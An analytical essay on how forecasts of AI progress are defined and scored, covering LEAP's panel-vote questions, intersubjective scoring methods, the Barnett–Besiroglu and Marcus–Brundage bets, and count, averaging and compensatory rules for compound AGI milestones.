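Ezra Karger, an economist who works on LEAP, gave another reason. Suppose a stubborn panelist called Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob can still make a useful forecast of how his colleagues will vote, and the institute can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. If Bob says there is a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", he may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and the panel will judge it correctly, or that the panelists will vote at random.

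Karger's team also trusts the panel as a whole more than any single expert. This makes mathematical sense if panelists make independent mistakes. When each of 339 people has a 60% chance of choosing the right one of two answers, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time, but only about 60% of the votes are correct. LEAP asked for the share of votes, so the forecasts include individual mistakes that a majority vote would have cancelled out.

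In the comments on Bouchard's post, Connacher Murphy, the LEAP paper's first author, defended the best-match rule because it allows for jagged progress, in which AI is far ahead in some areas and behind in others. This is an advantage over the all-conditions rule. A panel can still choose "rapid" if no robot can do plumbing, whereas Metaculus's general question can stay open just because no AI can assemble a model Ferrari. But readers can't tell from the panel's vote which capabilities were missing. Murphy thought adding more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse.

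titotal proposed asking for several numbers: the expert's own probability for each scenario, the chance that each will win the vote, and the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. The first would show what experts believe, and the institute could score the others. It could drop one of those if the survey became too long. This seems clearly better than the original question, since even one extra number would have prevented most of the confusion.

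### Was the slow scenario slow?

Bouchard's first complaint was that the scenarios offer no option for less progress than the slow one, which already includes AI that can do half of eight-hour freelance software jobs, write songs as good as those from a major record label and unload a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of such capabilities by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. As evidence about the robots, Bouchard cited a Metaculus forecast of a reliable household robot by mid-2032 and a Morgan Stanley analyst, known for his optimism, who expected one around 2035.

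Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, replied that the "slow" scenario is also the best match for even slower progress. He thought most of that scenario was close to what AI could already do in 2025. Murphy reported that some people thought it had already happened.

The 1 in 1,000 estimate now looks far too low for the software part, since even the lower of METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol was above 11 hours, although the tasks were tidier than freelance work. The part about robots is more doubtful.

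Tereick is right that people who see less progress can still vote "slow", but that verdict would cover both a world with dishwasher robots and one in which AI stopped improving in 2025. Likewise, "rapid" covers everything from prize-winning novels to superintelligence.

Bouchard also worried about anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards whatever a question presents as normal. Calling this scenario "slow" may suggest that less progress is hardly worth considering. Tereick didn't rule this out, but experts expected only 28% of the votes to go to "slow", which suggested to him that most of them didn't find the scenario wildly wrong as a minimum level of progress. Bouchard answered that people could use this defence whatever the result, and that only a second version of the question could measure the wording's effect.

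That reply is correct, and wording can greatly change people's answers. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. Estimates of very small probabilities are unusually sensitive to the format, though, so any effect on the LEAP scenarios was probably much smaller.

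### Can a panel reward honest opinions?

When no outside result exists, an organiser can score people by comparing their answers with other people's. Murphy and colleagues call such methods "intersubjective metrics". The institute plans to use one to encourage honest votes in 2030, but had not chosen which one when it published the paper.

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the best-known one, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person gives an opinion and also predicts how common each opinion will be. An opinion earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

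score for an opinion = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is a geometric mean. With invented numbers for the 2030 vote, the scores would be:

| Vote | Average prediction | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 20% | −0.41 |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rapid | 20% | 30% | +0.41 |

"Moderate" wins the vote, but the people who chose "rapid" get the best scores for their opinions. (Everyone also earns points for predicting the shares accurately.)

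This rewards honesty because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. Someone who thinks progress was rapid has presumably seen evidence for it, and others may have seen the same evidence. She should therefore expect "rapid" to be more common than a typical panelist predicts, which makes it her best answer. Prelec proved that answering honestly is each panelist's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have observed since.

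The truth serum needs both an opinion and a prediction from each person. LEAP's 2025 question collected only predictions, so the method couldn't be applied to it. Adding titotal's question about what experts themselves believe would have supplied something close to the missing opinions.

Other methods score probabilities against a substitute for the outcome. Jens Witkowski and colleagues developed a general version, called proxy scoring, in 2017. In reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters try to predict another group's median forecast. According to Murphy and colleagues, forecasts combined in a similar way have been accurate.

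Suppose Mira reports q, and her score is its squared distance from the other group's figure z. If she expects z to be m on average, then:

expected score = (q − m)² + variance of z

She should therefore report m, the figure she expects from the others. m equals her own belief only if she expects the others to be right on average, given everything she knows.

If Mira works at an AI company and has seen an unreleased robot, she might give rapid progress a 60% chance but expect the other group to say 20%. Reciprocal scoring would reward her for saying 20% and keeping her knowledge to herself. LEAP avoids this problem by letting panelists skip questions on which they have inside information, but this also removes some of the best-informed people from those questions.

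Forecasters could also settle on a number unrelated to the truth. If everyone expects everyone else to say 50%, they can all say 50% and get perfect scores. A well-known published forecast would also be an obvious number to agree on, and looking it up takes much less work than finding the truth. This weakens the usual argument that people who can't communicate will find the truth the most obvious thing to agree on.

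None of these methods can detect a mistake that everyone shares. If a company faked a demonstration and the whole panel believed it, the panelists could honestly agree on the wrong answer.

A vote is more reliable when the voters are specialists answering a narrow question. One LEAP question is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. If people report a solution made with AI's help, five mathematicians from the relevant field will judge from the same proof whether AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI, though they may still disagree.

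### A majority vote on AGI

In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system with these properties:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
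- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The definition requires a system to succeed at enough of the tasks in every occupation, so a system that falls short in just one occupation isn't AGI. But nobody is likely to test every occupation, so panelists will have to judge from whatever evidence they have seen. People may also overlook small differences in wording. A footnote in the institute's own summary describes the system as outperforming "the top human performance", a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

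The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to quote 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. But that date assumes that the panel will agree at some point before 2100, and experts give this only an 80% chance. The overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. (This is rough, because medians of different people's answers don't combine exactly.)

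The forecast is also of the date when a majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists, which might be years after it appears. If AGI arrived in 2045 and the share of panelists who accepted this rose from 20% that year by five percentage points a year, a majority would agree only after 2051. The panel could also agree too early, if an impressive product persuaded people before it met the definition.

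A majority rule suits this question better than a vote share because independent mistakes largely cancel out, but it can't resolve disagreements about what the definition means. If 45% of panelists think AGI exists and 45% think it doesn't, the 10% who are unsure which tasks are "economically useful" will decide the answer.

### Asking for the probability directly

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues used the same kind of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, March 2026), but they asked for the probability of each one. Their respondents were economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public.

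People also forecast the American economy, both overall and assuming each scenario had happened. The median person in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%. In the rapid scenario, economists expected 3.5% by 2050. They also expected the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% now to 55%.

The two sets of forecasts help to show why people disagree. In this invented example, Tom and Anna both expect less growth than Mira, but for different reasons:

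| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 40% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Tom | 10% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Anna | 40% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Tom disagrees with Mira about AI, and Anna disagrees with her about economics, but you could not tell this from their overall forecasts alone. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreements about the long-run economy were mostly like Anna's. They differed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how quickly it would arrive.

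This calculation should use the probability of a scenario, not its expected share of the panel's vote. If Mira gave rapid progress a 23% chance, her overall growth forecast should be about 2.5%. A researcher who instead used her 35% estimate of the vote share would get 2.7%, and the difference would look like an inconsistency in her economic forecasts.

The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. LEAP's experts expected only 28% of the votes to go to "slow". The wording could explain the gap, but so could the fact that the two surveys had different respondents and were run at different times. LEAP's economists mostly agreed with its other experts, so the difference in professions may not explain much. To measure the effect of wording, the institute would need to give each version to a randomly chosen half of the same panel.

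Asking people directly gives a clearer picture of what they believe, but nobody can score those beliefs until someone decides which scenario happened. The same is true of economic forecasts that depend on a scenario. The government will publish the growth figures, but a forecast of growth after rapid progress can be scored only if progress was rapid.

This matters more now that the Forecasting Research Institute uses such scenarios as conditions in LEAP. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes questions about how rapid progress would change the risk of serious harm. In its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that, after rapid progress, advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050.

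Suppose the institute uses the 2030 vote to decide which of these forecasts to score, and 339 panelists split 45% for moderate, 40% for rapid and 15% for slow. If nine people switched from "moderate" to "rapid", different forecasts would count. The institute could instead weight each forecast by its scenario's share of the vote, as long as it announced this rule before people made their forecasts.

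## What changes if some conditions may fail?

Under a count rule, a forecast can come true even if AI never meets some of the conditions. If ten independent conditions each have an 80% chance, AI has an 11% chance of meeting all ten but a 68% chance of meeting at least eight.

The 68% is the sum of three cases. There are 45 ways to choose which two conditions fail, and each has a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², so the chance of meeting exactly eight is 30%. The chance of exactly nine is 27%, and the chance of all ten is 11%. For n independent conditions that each have probability p, the general formula is:

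P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j conditions out of n.

| Chance of each condition | All ten | At least eight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 70% | 3% | 38% |
| 80% | 11% | 68% |
| 90% | 35% | 93% |

Two people who disagree only slightly about each condition can therefore disagree a lot about whether enough conditions will hold. If one thinks each condition is 70% likely and the other thinks 80%, they should give the forecast probabilities of 38% and 68%, respectively.

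Correlation always raises the chance of meeting all ten of these conditions, but it can raise or lower the chance of satisfying a count rule. In the earlier example with a fast world and a slow one, it raises the chance of meeting all ten from 11% to 31% and lowers the chance of meeting at least eight from 68% to 63%. If the ten conditions always succeed or fail together, both chances are 80%.

A count rule also makes the expected date earlier. In the earlier example, ten independent conditions each had a median date at the start of 2030, and the median date for meeting all ten was the middle of 2034. The median for meeting any eight of them is about the end of 2031, and for any two out of seven such conditions it is autumn 2027.

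A count rule is attractive mainly because one bad condition can't block the whole forecast. If nobody ever runs one of the ten tests, the all-conditions forecast can't come true, but AI still has a 44% chance of meeting at least eight of the other nine. If Anthony had asked for any three of the four conditions in Metaculus's weak question, Montezuma's Revenge would not matter, and the question would depend on the Turing test instead.

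Missed detections also matter less, but false passes become more likely. If each test detects its capability 95% of the time, a system with all ten capabilities has a 99% chance of passing at least eight tests, compared with a 60% chance of passing all ten. If each test also has a 5% false-pass rate, a system that lacks three of the capabilities has a 10% chance of passing at least eight.

Under a count rule, a forecast that requires "at least eight of ten" conditions can come true without the two hardest, and one that requires "at least two of seven" can come true without the five hardest. People often include hard conditions because those are closest to what they mean by general ability, but these conditions may have no effect on the result.

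### Two of seven milestones

In April 2022 a writer on an online forum claimed there was a more than 30% chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this "strongly overstated" and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They bet that no more than one of these seven things would happen by January 1, 2026:

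- A model scores above 80% in every one of the 57 subjects in MMLU.
- A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion through cloud computing companies.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS with the first program it writes for each.
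- An AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
- A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads them from an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, in less than 120% of the time a person takes.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered a bet at even odds for 2026, and a second bet on the same list for 2030 at three to one in their favour. Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against their $500 on the 2026 bet, so he needed to think two or more milestones at least 50% likely. Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 bet, so he needed a probability of at least 75%.

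A person can bet at odds like these without expecting to win. Barnett wrote at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. He took it because, at three to one, he would make money on average if he had more than a 25% chance of winning.

Several readers complained that the offer didn't contradict the original claim. Someone could think dangerous AI is 30% likely without thinking two of these milestones are 50% likely. Barnett and Besiroglu replied that the milestones fell far short of general AI, so anyone who gave general AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. One of the two said they would be "genuinely baffled" if general AI were imminent while robots still couldn't wash dishes. A reader answered that an AI might take over every country on earth without being able to wash dishes. Barnett and Besiroglu's rule didn't require dishwashing, though, since any two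 of the other six milestones were enough.

### Conceding early

That summer Google's Minerva model solved about half of the MATH problems, and Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%. In November he said he would probably lose. He conceded on March 16, 2023, and Besiroglu on December 23, 2023.

Barnett conceded although he didn't think he had lost yet. He wanted to settle the matter and thought a late win would probably rest on a technicality. One of the two people on the other side accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor".

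Barnett later reviewed the list in a comment on the offer and concluded that he had reasoned poorly about almost every item. He had believed other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. When he finally downloaded it, he estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods. The previous record of 6.9% also came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model, so it was poor evidence of what larger models could do.

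The other milestones had similar problems. Anyone can get 25% on MMLU by guessing. APPS accepted some incorrect programs because its tests didn't catch their mistakes. Computing power for the largest training runs was doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would be enough to reach the hardware milestone. And 100,000 miles is less than most people drive in their lives. Only the dishwashing robot still looked like a good prediction to him.

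Barnett and Besiroglu had to be right about at least six of the seven milestones to win. Reading the test questions for an hour would have helped them more than a better general theory of AI progress.

### Do weak milestones guarantee a loss?

One reader doubted that Barnett's list of weaknesses meant he would lose. If a common factor drives AI progress, the milestones should tend to succeed or fail together, so seven weak milestones aren't seven independent chances to lose.

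Suppose each of seven milestones has a 30% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that at least two happen is 67%. If they always happen together, it is only 30%. An in-between case has two equally likely worlds, a fast one where each milestone has a 50% chance and a slow one where each has a 10% chance. If the milestones are independent within each world, the chance of at least two is 54%.

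But if two milestones are each nearly certain, a bet that they won't both happen will probably lose, however they are correlated. If each has a 90% chance, the chance of both is at least 80%. Another reader made roughly this argument in March 2023. He thought that GPT-4 had probably met the MMLU milestone and that competition between OpenAI and Google practically guaranteed a $1 billion training run.

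Barnett thought this reader was overconfident on both. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but that didn't mean it scored 80% in each of the 57 subjects. The $1 billion also had to go into a single model, so a $2 billion supercomputer that trained ten models wouldn't necessarily count. He conceded the bet while still disputing that any particular pair of milestones was certain. These positions are consistent because he could win only if none of the 21 pairs happened.

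### What had happened by the deadline

By January 1, 2026, the list looked roughly like this:

| Milestone | Had it happened? |
|---|---|
| IMO gold medal | Yes, in July 2025 |
| 90% on MATH | Yes, in 2024, unless training on the test questions rules it out |
| $1 billion training run | Depends on how one counts the cost |
| 80% in every MMLU subject | Doubtful |
| 80% on competition-level APPS | Nobody seems to have published such a score |
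| Dishwashing robot | No |
| Tesla's error rate | No; Tesla had not published the figures required |

OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on MATH in 2024. The bet's terms excluded models that had trained on the test questions, and researchers had reported signs of such training that February, so a stubborn bettor could have disputed the result. The IMO gold is much harder to dispute because the 2025 problems were new.

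The chips labs used in 2023 cost about $25,000 each, so $1 billion would buy 40,000 of them. By 2025 xAI was training models on more than 100,000 chips. But the detailed criteria based the cost of each run on cloud rates, and renting chips for a few months is much cheaper than buying them. Average MMLU scores had passed 90%, but even an excellent model may score below 80% in a few subjects because their answer keys are faulty.

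So Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost by July 2025 at the latest, more than two years after Barnett conceded. Because the bet used a count rule, it could still be settled without the APPS milestone after developers moved on to harder benchmarks. However, only two milestones clearly happened, both about mathematics, and neither of the two that involved the physical world did.

Barnett accordingly moved his median date for an AI that could do very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that would radically transform human life from about 2070 to 2047. One reader thought that losing the bet should have changed his forecasts much more, since he had offered it as a test of short timelines. Barnett disagreed, because regulation or a war could delay that transformation for a long time even if AI software became very impressive. Soon after offering the bet, he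 had written that he saw "a huge gap" between AI doing well on a few benchmarks and AI reshaping the economy.

### Eight of ten tasks

In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set a far higher standard. Marcus is the critic who objected to Scott Alexander's victory in the picture bet, and Brundage is an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On December 30, 2024, they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses if it can, and Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses if it can't.

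At those odds, Brundage would need to be 91% confident to break even in an ordinary bet. But both men have pledged to donate the full amounts whoever wins, so the result only affects which charities get the money. The $20,000 is therefore a weaker sign of how confident Brundage is than it appears, although both say the odds reflect his strong confidence.

They left out tasks that involve physical action, partly so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in hardware. These are the ten they chose, with a rough judgement of where each stood in December 2026:

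| Task | Status |
|---|---|
| Watch a new film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions | Arguable |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions | Arguable |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Arguable |
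| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Arguable |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Arguable |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | Not met |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Arguable |
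| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Probably met, but untested |

Marcus and Brundage expected an ordinary adult to manage four of the ten tasks and a human expert to manage two more. The other four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do. Brundage could lose the bet even if a system matched a typical expert at everything, because it might succeed at only six tasks. One reader told Marcus that the terms favored him, because prize-winning books and discoveries would show much more than general ability.

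### The rules for judging

A panel that both men agree on will decide the bet. The judges can consult anyone and take months to decide. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed at reasonable cost, on the grounds that people also watch films before they write good screenplays. This rule is looser than the single-system requirement in Metaculus's questions.

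The judges are to decide whether each task is technically feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They shouldn't count a task as failed just because no company has tried it. This rule solves the main problem with Metaculus's weak question, which is that nobody has much reason to run the test. But the judges may then have to estimate what a system could do with those resources, which is itself a kind of forecast.

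The mathematics task covered "arbitrary proofs" until the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The amended version covers only proofs that rely on theorems and definitions in existing libraries of formal mathematics, or that need a limited amount of extra reading to connect to them. The limit on extra reading was still "to be announced" when the amendment was published. An AI would succeed by converting 20 papers from different areas of mathematics with no failures.

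This puts an all-conditions rule inside one condition of a count rule. A system that converts 95% of such papers correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. To have a 50% chance of getting all 20 right, it would need to convert about 97% correctly.

### How many tasks can AI do now?

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* on September 2 that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he put the number for the end of 2025 at no more than four, and maybe none. Taylor graded that forecast as correct in *2025 in AI predictions* and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

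"Approximately zero" is hard to defend for mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples, verified by formal proof checkers, for more than a dozen open questions. AI has since settled much more famous problems. Formalising an existing proof should generally be easier than finding a new one and formalising it. But nobody seems to have run the 20-paper test, and old papers often skip steps their authors thought obvious.

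It is less clear whether AI meets the video game condition. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red in May after months of play and about 112,000 steps, and in June a Fable model beat Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. These games are decades old, so both models' training data probably included information about them. In Slay the Spire 2, a newer card game, AI agents using software designed for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one. That may satisfy "the basics", but the bet covers "almost any new video game", and a few successes can't establish that.

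The evidence on code also points both ways. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes very large software engineering projects that AI can often complete when checking the result is easy and cheap. That is well beyond 10,000 lines in scale, but "often" isn't "reliably", and a program for a non-expert user may be hard to check. When Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked Claude Code to copy an interactive web page for an economic model, it produced something that worked but was full of factual errors and missing parts. He gave AI only a 10% chance of getting this right on its first try by the end of 2026. (Few human programmers write 10,000 lines without a bug, so a literal reading would exclude them as well.)

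For obituaries and legal briefs, the result depends on how many samples the judges check, which the terms don't specify. If a system invents a case in one brief out of 50, it would write ten briefs without inventing a case 82% of the time, but 100 only 13% of the time.

The film task is probably harder than the one about novels, because current models still make more mistakes with pictures than with text. Writing good enough to win a prize seems furthest away. Even Planned Obsolescence, which describes AI progress as faster than expected, cites "how poor AI agents' writing still is" as a reason AI might not produce a publishable mathematics paper by itself this year.

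The remaining condition is scientific discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and a proof of an old conjecture isn't necessarily a paradigm shift, but a judge might reasonably count a proof as an equivalent achievement if it introduces a new method and people gave the AI little help.

A generous judge could therefore already count seven tasks as done, the six easier ones and the conversion of proofs, or eight if mathematical research counts as a scientific discovery. A strict judge who required a documented, reliable demonstration of each task could still agree with Marcus that AI has done almost none of them. The result may therefore depend as much on the choice of judges as on any new model in the remaining year.

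### What are Brundage's chances?

Suppose AI does the six easier tasks. It then needs two of the four hardest. If each of those has an independent 30% chance, the probability that at least two succeed is:

1 − 0.7⁴ − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 35%

If AI manages only five of the six easier tasks, it needs three of the four hardest, and the probability drops to 8%. Brundage is therefore unlikely to win if AI fails on films or video games.

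The equal 30% figures no longer look realistic, because mathematics has moved so far ahead of the other three. If AI is certain to convert the proofs and all six easier tasks go well, it needs just one of the prize-level tasks. The chance of that is 66% if each has a 30% chance, and 27% if each has a perhaps more sensible 10% chance.

In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Brundage a 17% chance. They would have given that forecast if they took the six easier tasks for granted and gave AI about one chance in five on each of the four hardest. On related questions with a 2030 deadline, Metaculus users gave 99% for reading a novel and 90% for converting proofs. AI can therefore be very likely to do some of the tasks while Brundage is unlikely to win, because his chances depend on how likely AI is to do the seventh and eighth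 easiest.

### Averaging over ten abilities

Count rules ignore how far a system scores above or below the pass mark on each condition. If the pass mark is 80%, a score of 79% counts the same as a score of 0%. Averaging rules use that information, but they let a very good result make up for a very bad one.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of results on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points:

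| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The tests don't cover physical skills. They are task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed dataset, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Anyone can grade a system by hand, though two graders may reach different totals.

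Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the label AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks for every ability. Their definition of AGI is therefore an all-conditions rule. Below 100%, the total acts as an averaging rule, so a forecast that some model will reach 90% by 2028 could come true even if the model lacked one ability altogether.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storing long-term memories. It would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited its usefulness, so they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total. They also warn that strengths can hide weaknesses when a system is in use. For example, a model that can't remember last week's work might be given a very long document about it every time it starts. This is inefficient, and they expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of experience.

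Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting scores a slow system as no less impaired than one without long-term memory, even though only the slow system can learn and build on its experience. Reynolds proposes weighting each ability partly by how closely it is related to general intelligence in people and partly by how many other abilities rely on it.

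The example weights in the same paper make the memory problem slightly worse, because they give 14% to reasoning and 13% to mathematics but only 7% to storing memories. With these weights, GPT-5 would score 64% instead of 57%, and a system with no long-term memory could reach 93% instead of 90%. Any weighted average has this weakness unless one ability gets nearly all the weight.

Reynolds separately objects that a single test can't show whether an ability lasts, a problem that no choice of weights can fix. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, the first score is a poor guide to how useful the model would be at work. Reynolds wants evaluators to test again after a delay and without outside aids, and to report how stable the profile is.

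### Averages that punish weakness

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten abilities but changes the kind of average. A generalised mean of n scores s₁ to sₙ is:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The number p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the combined score is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean when p is −1, and approaches the lowest score as p falls further. For scores of 90 and 10, these four values are 50, 30, 18 and 10.

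Fourati scores GPT-5 at 58% with the ordinary average (one percentage point more than in the table above), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. He recommends averaging Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

The geometric mean is good at exposing a serious weakness, but GPT-5's score of 16% isn't meaningful because it depends on how zeros are handled. One score of zero makes the true geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 39%. His combined measure partly has the same problem.

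He also argues that 24% is a better fit than 58% for GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. This is weak support because the percentages come from different scales, and scores on a harder or easier reasoning test could have matched almost any version of the average.

A forecaster using the geometric mean should also pay most attention to the weakest ability, because the forecast depends mostly on it. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by three points, while its geometric mean would rise from 16% to above 50%.

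### Composite indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the scores of many models on many benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is. It doesn't need a score for every model on every benchmark, and it has no fixed list of abilities. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks when the best models all score near the top of the old ones, so an index like this stays useful much longer than a list written in 2020 or 2022.

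However, the resulting number is harder to interpret. Cotra forecast a score of 169 on the index by the end of 2026, but that score doesn't show whether a model can remember what it learned yesterday or which jobs it can do. And since the index depends on which benchmarks exist, it covers the abilities that people have found easy to test. That may be why two models with about the same index score were 17 points apart when Epoch AI's staff graded their work by hand.

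A forecast about any composite score also needs a rule for missing or revised results. If an evaluator couldn't test long-term memory and averaged the other nine abilities, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 63%. Leaving out a test raises an average most when the system would have done unusually badly on it, so a developer would prefer to skip that test.

### Pass marks that allow compensation

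Examiners call a rule "compensatory" if a high mark in one part can make up for a low mark in another. Most American states grade their bar exam this way. Multiple-choice questions and written work each count for half of the total, and only the total has to reach the pass mark.

Candidates who are slightly above the standard are much more likely to pass under such rules. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 91% on each of ten exams with 500 questions, and the pass mark is 90%. It has only an 11% chance of passing all ten, because a little bad luck on any one exam is enough to fail. It has a 99% chance of averaging at least 90% over all 5,000 questions. But a model with perfect scores on nine exams and zero on the tenth would also pass, because its average would be 90%.

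Some exams combine the two approaches. From 2002 to 2013, candidates for the GED, an American equivalent of a high-school diploma, needed an average of 450 points over five tests and at least 410 on each. The average was the main requirement, and the minimum kept anyone from passing without knowing any mathematics, for example.

The same design would suit a compound AI forecast. A question writer could require an average of 80% over the ten abilities and at least 50% in each. GPT-5, which averaged 57%, would have fallen well short of the required average and missed the minimum in five abilities: working memory, storing memories, retrieving them, vision and speed. A later model that averaged 90% but couldn't store any memories would also fail. The minimum should be low enough that ordinary test errors rarely decide the result, since a minimum of 80% in every ability would bring back the all-conditions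 rule.

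## What has been learned from grading AI forecasts afterwards?

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked readers to forecast eleven facts about AI at the end of 2025. Each was a single number or official rating, so the answers are a good record of how forecasts about single measures turn out. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which publishes its own AI forecasts.

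The 421 forecasters were an unusual group. Most had come through X or AI Digest's newsletter, and 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
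|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human experts' solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software bugs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
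| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good except on Cybench, where some people had wrongly expected companies to withhold high hacking scores. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half.

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the score jumped. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low and those made afterwards were about 10% too high, so the errors offset each other in the combined median.

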